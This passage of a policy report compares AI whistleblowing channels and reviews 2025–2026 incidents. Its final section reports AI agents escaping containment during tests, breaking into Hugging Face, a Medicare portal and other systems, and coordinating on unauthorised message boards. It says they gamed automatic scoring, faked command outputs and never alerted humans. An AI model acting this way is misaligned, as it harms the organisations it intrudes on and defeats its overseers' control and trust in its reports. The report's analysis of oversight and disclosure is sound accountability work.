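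It is reasonable for investigators to consult a manager about discipline, because somebody has to carry it out. But whether the executive hid a test result is a question of fact, and investigators should not need anyone's agreement to answer it. The appropriate manager for a senior executive is presumably the chief executive, who may want the launch just as much. OpenAI could let investigators finalise their findings and send them to a board committee before discussing discipline with management.

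The policy gives an evaluator who disagrees with the result no way to appeal. OpenAI warns that not every safety concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. That warning is fair when people have weighed the same evidence and reached different views, but it is a poor reason to deny an appeal to someone who believes the decision makers never saw the evidence.

The evaluator's best protection is that she can go outside this process at any time. Under the policy, staff are always free to report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI beforehand, and OpenAI promises to protect them from retaliation if they act in good faith. The policy names Congress as one such authority and links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page. It is broader in places than California law. It covers reports to Congress, whereas LawAI doubts that the "federal authority" in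 section 1107.1 includes members of Congress, and its promise of protection extends to contractors. The freedom to report outside also gives a Compliance officer a reason not to suppress the evaluator's report, since she could go to the attorney general immediately.

The outside authorities on OpenAI's list are all government bodies. The list does not include the press or independent safety evaluators, and how staff may talk to evaluators came into dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. In its summary, OpenAI also notes that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure. According to an appendix to the policy, EU law may also protect staff in the European Union who go public because they reasonably believe that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. An evaluator in San Francisco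 who feared that the executive would delete the test records would have no equivalent right.

### The case for ordinary discussion

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best raised in research, product and launch discussions, because evaluating them requires a lot of context. This is a good argument. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 12% of attempts. Whether that matters depends on how hard the task was, what the model could do before, and which safeguards the released version will have. The people who built the test can probably judge this better than a compliance officer. A formal complaint may make them defensive, and it takes longer than a conversation.

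Ordinary discussion works only if everyone taking part has the evidence, so it can't be relied on when a test has been suppressed. The policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and "informed by meaningful debate". If the executive kept the failed result out of the debate, the evaluator's colleagues may sincerely tell her that the decision met all three criteria.

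OpenAI's stated aim for escalated concerns fits her case much better. Compliance is supposed to establish whether the right people are deciding "based on sufficient information". Taken literally, this means Compliance should send a hidden test result to the board committee without first judging how dangerous the model is. The weakness is that Compliance isn't required to send the result.

### How the policy has changed

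OpenAI (2024) published the first version of its policy, which was three pages long, that October. It relied heavily on the legal team, whose duty is to the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed it with outside specialists and gave OpenAI 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI judged that the 13-page policy of January 2026 at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

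AIWI calls two of the three critical improvements partial. These are the larger role for Compliance, which reduces but may not remove the legal team's influence, and the separate procedure for safety concerns. The third is a set of time limits. OpenAI promises an acknowledgement within two days, an update within 30 days and, for some cases, a check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing them.

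AIWI also found four duties under SB 53 that the policy does not mention: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, yearly notice to staff of their rights, and a separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all four in practice. The lack of monthly updates matters most for safety concerns, because the 30-day update appears only in the misconduct procedure. When someone reports a catastrophic risk, as the law intends, OpenAI promises only to tell them when the review has ended.

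AIWI also credits OpenAI for not limiting the anonymous channel to covered employees. But it warns that company promises may not be legally enforceable, particularly where an employment contract lets the company dismiss people at will. An evaluator should therefore find out which promises repeat a legal duty before she relies on the others.

### What other companies disclose

OpenAI had still published more than its competitors by January 2026. Anthropic had released a policy on reporting failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's comparison does not mention Microsoft.

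xAI does have a policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a set of answers that companies gave for an index of their safety practices, records that xAI described its policy as non-public and applying only to its own employees. OpenAI answered with a link, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to answer.

AIWI thinks it unlikely that the unpublished policies are stronger than OpenAI's. That is a guess, since a company with an excellent channel might keep its policy private because its lawyers are cautious. Even then, applicants cannot compare employers, and an employee who wants to read the policy may have to look it up on a company system that records who opened it. Publishing the policy would be easy and would let outsiders find contradictions and omissions before somebody's job depended on them.

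### The board or the auditors

The obvious remedy for Compliance's discretion is to make a committee of independent directors responsible for the channel. The committee would appoint the person who runs the channel, set that person's pay, and approve any dismissal. AIWI found no direct way for an OpenAI employee to appeal a disputed outcome to the existing Safety and Security Committee, which could hear appeals without new legislation.

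The directors would still depend on the staff who handle the reports, as Wells Fargo's audit committee did, and most directors would have trouble interpreting an evaluation of a model's ability to help make a weapon. The reporting software could send each safety report to the committee and to Compliance at the same time. Compliance could still investigate and recommend that the directors do nothing, but it could no longer keep the report from them. Directors would have more to read, and more people might recognise an anonymous author, but this seems worthwhile for reports that accuse an executive or concern a launch within the next month.

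A company could instead choose its internal auditors to receive reports. Internal audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, and in many companies its head reports to the board's audit committee as well as to management. Auditors have no product to launch and are used to demanding records. To investigate a suppressed test, they would mainly need to find out whether someone ran it, what the result was and who received it, which they could do without deciding how dangerous the model is. They would be less useful to an employee who thinks a test everyone has seen was too easy.

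If auditors run the channel, they cannot give the board an independent opinion on how well it works. It may be better to leave the channel with Compliance and have the auditors check the reports that Compliance closes. Suppose Compliance closes 100 safety reports in a year without escalating them, and five of those should have been escalated. If auditors re-examine 20 of the 100 at random, they have a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five.

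Someone who buried a particular report would face only a 20% chance of discovery. In the first example, the head of the product stood to lose $200,000 if the directors found out, and it took a 40% chance to deter him. Auditors could make up the difference by examining every closed report that names an executive. Employees who distrusted both departments would still need a way to reach the board, because the auditors may also depend on the chief executive for their budget or promotions.

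### The federal bill

A proposed federal law would protect AI staff outside California and cover dangers below California's threshold. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would forbid retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities" or "AI violations". The first term covers security lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second includes breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

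This standard has no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026 through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to show that it would injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, but could plausibly have called it a substantial and specific danger. A general worry that the company rushes its model testing would probably not be specific enough.

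The bill would protect reports to employers as well as to the government, which avoids the gap that *Digital Realty* exposed in Dodd-Frank. It would also bar contracts that force employees to arbitrate such disputes privately. It offers no financial awards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so the SEC's programme would remain the better-paid route for the few AI safety problems that are also securities fraud. The bill also would not settle who should run a company's internal channel.

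In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extended protection to contractors, but according to Legal 500, the original bill already covered them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

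The defence bill has also moved slowly. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A month later Congress had still not passed a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain. The amendment will become law only if the bill passes and its final text includes the amendment. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

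Congress could also weaken the protection that California's staff already have. A package of AI bills in the House is meant to suspend, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. One author's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The June draft of the package, the Great American AI Act, included its own whistleblower protections. It is uncertain whether section 1107.1 would survive, since it is part of California's employment law but came from a frontier safety act. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the draft with Representative Lori Trahan, hoped to have a combined bill ready for a House vote in December.

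## The European AI Office: reporting directly to the regulator

An OpenAI evaluator who thinks an executive hid a failed test can report it to the European AI Office without telling the company. The Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. Since November 2025 it has had an online whistleblower tool that delivers reports straight to its staff, so nobody at the company can delay, reword or drop them. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) describes the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI.

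### The Whistleblower Directive

People who use the tool depend on an older law for protection against retaliation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, which they can run themselves or hand to a contractor. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, and within three months of acknowledging it, tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do. Only authorised staff may learn who made the report.

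The Directive's requirement of an "impartial" person is stricter than California's "reasonable internal process". But the Directive does not define "impartial" or set rules on who pays this person or who can dismiss them. A company could give the job to a compliance officer whose bonus depends on the chief executive, and it might take a lawsuit to establish whether that officer was impartial.

An employee who distrusts the internal channel can report directly to an authority without losing protection. Member states must encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation.

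The Directive also protects public disclosure, if the person meets one of these conditions:

1. She reported to an authority, whether or not she told her company first, and saw no appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases).
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage would be irreversible.
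3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably not get the breach fixed, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

The tester cannot wait three months, because her company will launch its model in nine days. If she went to a newspaper, she would probably have to rely on the second condition and hope that a court later agreed with her about the danger.

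An employee who claims retaliation under the Directive has to show only that she made a report and was then worse off. The court presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. Trevor Murray, who sued UBS under American law, had to show that his report had contributed to his dismissal. The Directive's ban on retaliation also covers ostracism and withheld training, which should matter to the AI company insider who feared subtle consequences more than dismissal. The ban protects contractors, whom California's law leaves out, as well as former employees and job applicants. An employment contract cannot waive this protection.

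The Directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, including attempts to hide a breach and breaches that are very likely to happen. Unlike California's definition of a catastrophic risk, it sets no minimum number of deaths. But it does not cover a danger that neither breaks a rule nor defeats its purpose.

### How the whistleblower tool works

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names.

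Each reporter gets a secure inbox. According to the European Commission, its staff can send questions there, and the reporter can answer them and follow the report's progress while remaining anonymous. This removes one of the usual drawbacks of anonymity, which is that investigators can't ask follow-up questions. NASA's analysts, by contrast, have to keep a pilot's name for a few days in case they need to phone.

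According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Office on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them. It also acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and to report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the tester wrote on a Monday, nine days before the launch, the confirmation would be due on launch day, and she might not learn whether the Office could take her case until nine days after the launch. The Office may move faster, but it has not promised to treat an imminent launch differently.

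The number of reports the AI Office has received through its tool does not appear to be public. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities and the investigations that follow, where these statistics are available centrally. The AI Office could publish the same statistics for its own tool so that outsiders could see how many reports led to an investigation.

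### What changed on 2 August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act, but only from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, reporters depended mainly on confidentiality. In a notice quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned them that the law would not protect them if an employer retaliated against them for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. The Directive already protected people who reported breaches of EU rules on product safety, consumer protection and privacy. AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, but a dismissed employee would have had to persuade a court of that.

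In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The amendments did not change Article 87 or its start date, so protection began on schedule. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the article unaltered.

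The postponement reduces what people can report, because a company cannot break a rule that does not yet apply. An engineer who finds that her company's recruitment software lacks the safeguards for high-risk systems may have no breach to report until December 2027.

Protection also depends on national law, because the Directive is addressed to governments, not employers. A national whistleblower law that lists the relevant EU acts one by one might need updating before it clearly covers the AI Act. An employee should check with a lawyer in her own country before relying on this protection.

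Where the protection applies, an employee is not liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that she needed to disclose the information to reveal a breach. She can also disclose trade secrets if she meets the Directive's conditions.

### Users and businesses

People outside AI companies have other routes. Neither of the two that the Office runs for them is anonymous.

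| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems the Office supervises |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | No | Breaches involving AI systems the Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers in Articles 53 to 55 |
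| Downstream channel | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | No | The duties in Articles 53 to 55 |

Articles 53 to 55 set the rules for the models themselves. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce severe risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents.

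The European Commission directs the public to the complaint tool, which does not cover any of these duties. A university researcher who discovers that a developer never tested its model for help with weapons therefore has no formal way to complain. She could raise the problem with the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can formally alert the Office to a risk, but they do not have to take it up.

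Downstream companies can complain about breaches of these duties, but they may be reluctant. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to sign a form and email it to the Office, and a small company that depends on one developer's model could lose its product if the developer cut it off. An engineer at that company may be better protected, and may protect the company better, if she reports through the whistleblower tool instead. The Directive covers breaches at organisations that people deal with through their work, and it forbids retaliation against a reporter's employer, including early termination of a contract.

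### A complaint about a chatbot

Suppose a lonely man in Ghent talks every night to a companion chatbot. It tells him it is a real woman and, over several months, persuades him to spend €4,000 on virtual gifts.

He first needs to identify a breach. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Act also bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. His complaint could cite both rules. If the chatbot had only given him bad financial advice, he might not have been able to cite either.

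He then has to work out who built the underlying model. If the chatbot's maker also developed the model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine, he can use the AI Office's complaint tool. If a small company built the chatbot on someone else's model, he must complain to a national authority in Belgium. Many users will not know which case applies. If he chooses the Office by mistake, it will tell him so and may forward his complaint if he consents. The Commission has warned that enforcement depends on member states giving their national authorities enough resources.

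On the form, he gives his name, contact details, the country and a detailed description of what happened. He should attach the conversations and the receipts. He gets a reference number, and the Office must take his complaint into account in its supervision. It can demand information from the company based on his complaint alone, but the Act does not require it to investigate or to answer him by any deadline.

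A national authority has more influence. If it has good reason to suspect a breach involving a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to assess the matter, and the Office must explain within four months whether it will act. It might therefore help him to contact the Belgian authority even when the Office is in charge.

He may also suspect that the model's developer never assessed the risk of manipulation. He cannot complain about that himself, because only companies that build on the model can. The company that sold him the gifts is one of them, but it is a conflicted intermediary. Another company using the same model could complain instead.

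A successful complaint would not get his €4,000 back, because fines go into the EU's budget. To get compensation, he would have to negotiate with the company or sue it. The complaint tool gives the regulator information but doesn't provide the remedy a grievance mechanism needs.

### What the Office can do with a report

Unlike NASA, the AI Office can compel a company to act. It can demand documents from model developers, ask for source code, and test the models itself. If it finds a serious problem, it can require corrections or restrict the model in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, whereas the largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

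The July amendments gave the Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises, such as a chatbot from a company that also developed the underlying model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff on the spot, but they have no right to enter an office in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office as enforcement began.

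The Office first used its new powers over model developers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler represents model providers and dealt with the process directly, so his date is probably right. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

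The requests' title, "Simple request for information", can mislead. A company may decline a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91, which governs requests about general-purpose models, requires the developer to supply the information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Office can fine a company for refusing a request, even if the company has broken no other rule.

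*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged these insufficient. That is a good sign, because the Office did not simply accept the companies' word, as the Post Office had accepted Fujitsu's about Horizon. But the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the episode does not show how the Office treats a report from an insider.

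An insider could make such requests much more effective. A regulator that does not know about a failed test may not ask for it, and may not notice if the company leaves it out. Suppose the Office has a 1% chance of detecting the omission on its own and a 50% chance after an insider describes the test. With the maximum fine of €300 million, the expected fine for hiding the test rises from €3 million to €150 million.

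The request could also expose the insider. The head of the product would quickly suspect the tester if the Office asked about her test, because only three people know the result. To protect her, the Office could ask every developer for complete records of its dangerous-capability tests before each launch, much as a company can inspect factory teams that have made no complaint.

### Does the Act apply to testing?

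Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Office's jurisdiction.

Their argument is strongest for a model that no customer has used and weaker for one that the company already sells, because the exemption covers only activity before release. A broader argument against them is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, and poor containment during tests may be evidence that a developer does neither properly for the models it has released. The Office seems to consider containment within its powers, since it asks in its requests whether models run in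 environments that they cannot break out of.

The dispute matters to the tester because her finding concerns a model nine days from launch. She may already be protected, because the Directive covers breaches that are very likely to occur and she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report falls within its scope. But if the lawyers are right, the Office might be unable to use its powers until after the launch. In that case, it could not replace an internal receiver who can stop the launch.

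The Office also faces outside pressure. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a law other than the AI Act, The Next Web reported. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and conducts the EU's trade policy, so punishing an American developer could expose the EU to trade retaliation. This conflict is much weaker than a manager's interest in his own bonus and may never affect a particular case, but it is still a reason to want published figures on what the Office does with reports.

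### An engineer in California

An engineer in California can use the tool, and the Office can demand documents from her employer if the company offers its models in the EU. But the Directive does not protect her against retaliation. According to AIWI, it covers people whose contracts are governed by EU law, so a colleague on an Irish contract who learned of the same failed test at work would be protected.

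American law does little to protect people who report to the AI Office. California's section 1107.1 does not cover reports to a foreign regulator. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so it probably does not cover documents sent to Brussels. OpenAI promises to protect staff who report to outside authorities, but a court might not enforce that promise.

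AIWI notes that she may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. She would have to report to the SEC separately, but writing to the AI Office first would not automatically disqualify her. People outside the United States similarly use the SEC's programme, and they received about a fifth of its awards in 2021.

Her main protection in Brussels is therefore anonymity, which is weak if few people know what she knows. She might still choose the AI Office for its expertise or its large fines, especially if the danger falls below California's threshold. If her report also qualifies under California law, she could send it to the attorney general on the same day. The company would risk a lawsuit if it dismissed her for the California report, though it might claim it would have dismissed her for the Brussels report anyway.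 She should speak to a lawyer before she sends either report.

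## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: who was told, and when

In four recent incidents, an AI company held records that people outside it needed and could not see.

1. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user over messages about gun violence, and in February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.
2. In July 2026 OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
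3. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
4. From April 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing broke into the systems of three organisations.

| | Tumbler Ridge | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first noticed | OpenAI's software, June 2025 | An OpenAI team saw early signs around 26 May; Hugging Face caught the break-in itself | OpenAI, in a review of old records, by 12 August | Anthropic, in a review of old records, 23–24 July |
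| Who knew inside the company | Reviewers, about a dozen staff, then leaders | On-call staff on 27 June, incident responders on 5 and 19 July | The security team, by 12 August | Not public |
| When the affected party learned | No warning before the attack | Knew of the break-in by 16 July and of OpenAI's role on 20 July | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September | Two on 27 July; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July |
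| When a government learned | After the attack on 10 February 2026 | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 11 September; prime minister's office on 19 September | No earlier report is public |
| When the public learned | 20 February 2026 | Break-in on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Late September | 30 July |

### Staff who wanted to tell the police

After OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, according to OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. Some urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect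 months ago*, which draws on the same report. The Journal relied on anonymous sources, though OpenAI has confirmed that it considered referring the account to the police.

OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company justified this restraint by saying that unannounced police visits can distress people and that referrals raise privacy concerns. These are serious reasons, because most people who write about violence never commit any. If two in every 1,000 such users went on to attack someone, referring all 1,000 would send the police to 998 people who would never attack anyone.

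But the police could have combined the messages with what they already knew. They had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. If such a history were ten times as common among attackers as among other flagged users, it would raise the risk from 0.2% to about 2%. Neither OpenAI nor the police could have made that calculation alone, because it requires both the messages and the police records.

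The requirement that a threat be "imminent" was also much of the problem. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a correct judgment of imminence in June 2025 would not have predicted it. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and it told the minister that it would refer the same account today, The Logic reported. The ban achieved little because the user had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named the shooter, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

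Who decided not to alert the police is in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people whose job included protecting the company's reputation blocked the staff's warning. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI in California, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times, 2026). The lawsuits may lead to the disclosure of the internal messages, as the sub-postmasters' case did with Fujitsu's error log.

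A reviewer who phoned the police would have disclosed a customer's private conversations after the company had decided not to. Whistleblower laws would probably have been little help, because the company's silence was not clearly illegal and SB 53 did not yet exist.

### Six weeks of warnings before Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board that agents had set up on an internal server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test could continue.

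On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the server. Responders opened an incident the next day and found that agents had taken control of the server. They rebuilt it, fixed the faults they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, 43 days after the first team's observation, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand what the agents' communication meant.

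Nothing published suggests that anyone hid the warning. OpenAI says such behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident and accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. A bypass channel would have helped only if someone on the first team had thought the message board worth reporting over a manager's head. But the on-call staff recognised the message board in June, and it isn't public whether they felt any pressure to keep the test running.

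Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in the files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI (2026) announced its role the next day. Hugging Face had noticed the harm before OpenAI did and had called the police, but identifying the attacker required OpenAI's records. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI describes contacts with Hugging Face, a software supplier and outside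 advisers, but no report to a government.

Critics wanted more details immediately, including how the agents had reasoned. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI said it would publish a technical report after its review, and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The technical report came 36 days after the first announcement. That is not long for such a complicated event, and a rushed account could have been wrong. The wait would matter more if other companies were running similar tests and needed the details to make those tests safe.

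### An email to a public mailbox

News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
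| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI did not know about the breach for most of that time. After the Hugging Face incident, it began a review of billions of agent runs, where it found the evidence. The first stage may be a day shorter, because TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August.

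OpenAI attributed the 29 days before its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was necessary, because the review had also turned up activity at three other Australian websites that officials later considered normal, and a false report about its own agent would have wasted time. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August and the evidence later. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed the vulnerability four days after reading the email.

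Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, called it unacceptable that OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox. Security researchers use that mailbox to report weaknesses. OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, but its email described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the security team's daily check, almost 36 hours later.

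The government was then slow to pass on the news. The agency told Australia's national cyber security centre on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard four days later. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Officials called the impact relatively minor, and no patient records appear to have been involved. News of a serious breach would have taken the same path, unless OpenAI treats serious breaches differently.

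### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, and had identified all three intrusions by the second. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

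Three days from discovery to notification is much better than 29, though Anthropic had fewer runs to search. Anthropic does not explain why it waited over a weekend to tell organisations whose credentials its models had taken. The intrusions had also gone unnoticed for up to three months, and Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have found them sooner by watching the tests as they ran or reading the records more thoroughly.

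Only six of the 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, so an outside auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Company staff can search everything, which makes them the best source for harm that the victims have missed, but they also choose whether to search. Anthropic searched because its competitor OpenAI had gone public, so OpenAI's announcement probably helped Anthropic's victims more than any reporting law did.

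In its own account, Anthropic argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because it had told Claude that the test had no internet access. It also reports that one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Readers may weigh those facts differently. When it published the account, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

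### What METR and Redwood Research could check

By then, METR had started a similar review at OpenAI. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. Some agents' reasoning included ethical doubts, but these rarely stopped them, and none tried to alert a human. In about 7% of the records, agents had successfully faked the output of some of their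 own commands. The fakes were small experiments, apparently aimed at the scoring software and not at people.

This gave the public a source other than the company for the number of agents involved, their reasoning and the evidence of tampering. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which complicates OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario".

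The investigators may have helped most by showing that their first evidence was incomplete. OpenAI initially gave them about 80 records of individual agents and then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from their copy of the agents' message board and found that 15 concerned the attack. Their records included only three of the agents that wrote those 15 messages. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the records covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, whose agents had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

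Second Sight had no complete list of the Post Office's files, so it could not measure what was missing from those it received. An investigator who cannot choose the files can still ask for a complete index, request a random sample from it, and count how many of those files arrive.

OpenAI still controlled a good deal:

- It set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators.
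- It could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, apart from redactions it explicitly notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.
- It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others.
- It did not let the investigators search its systems themselves or question the main model, which it had locked away from its own researchers too.

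The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, because there were too many for three people. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell whether the model's analysis was misleading.

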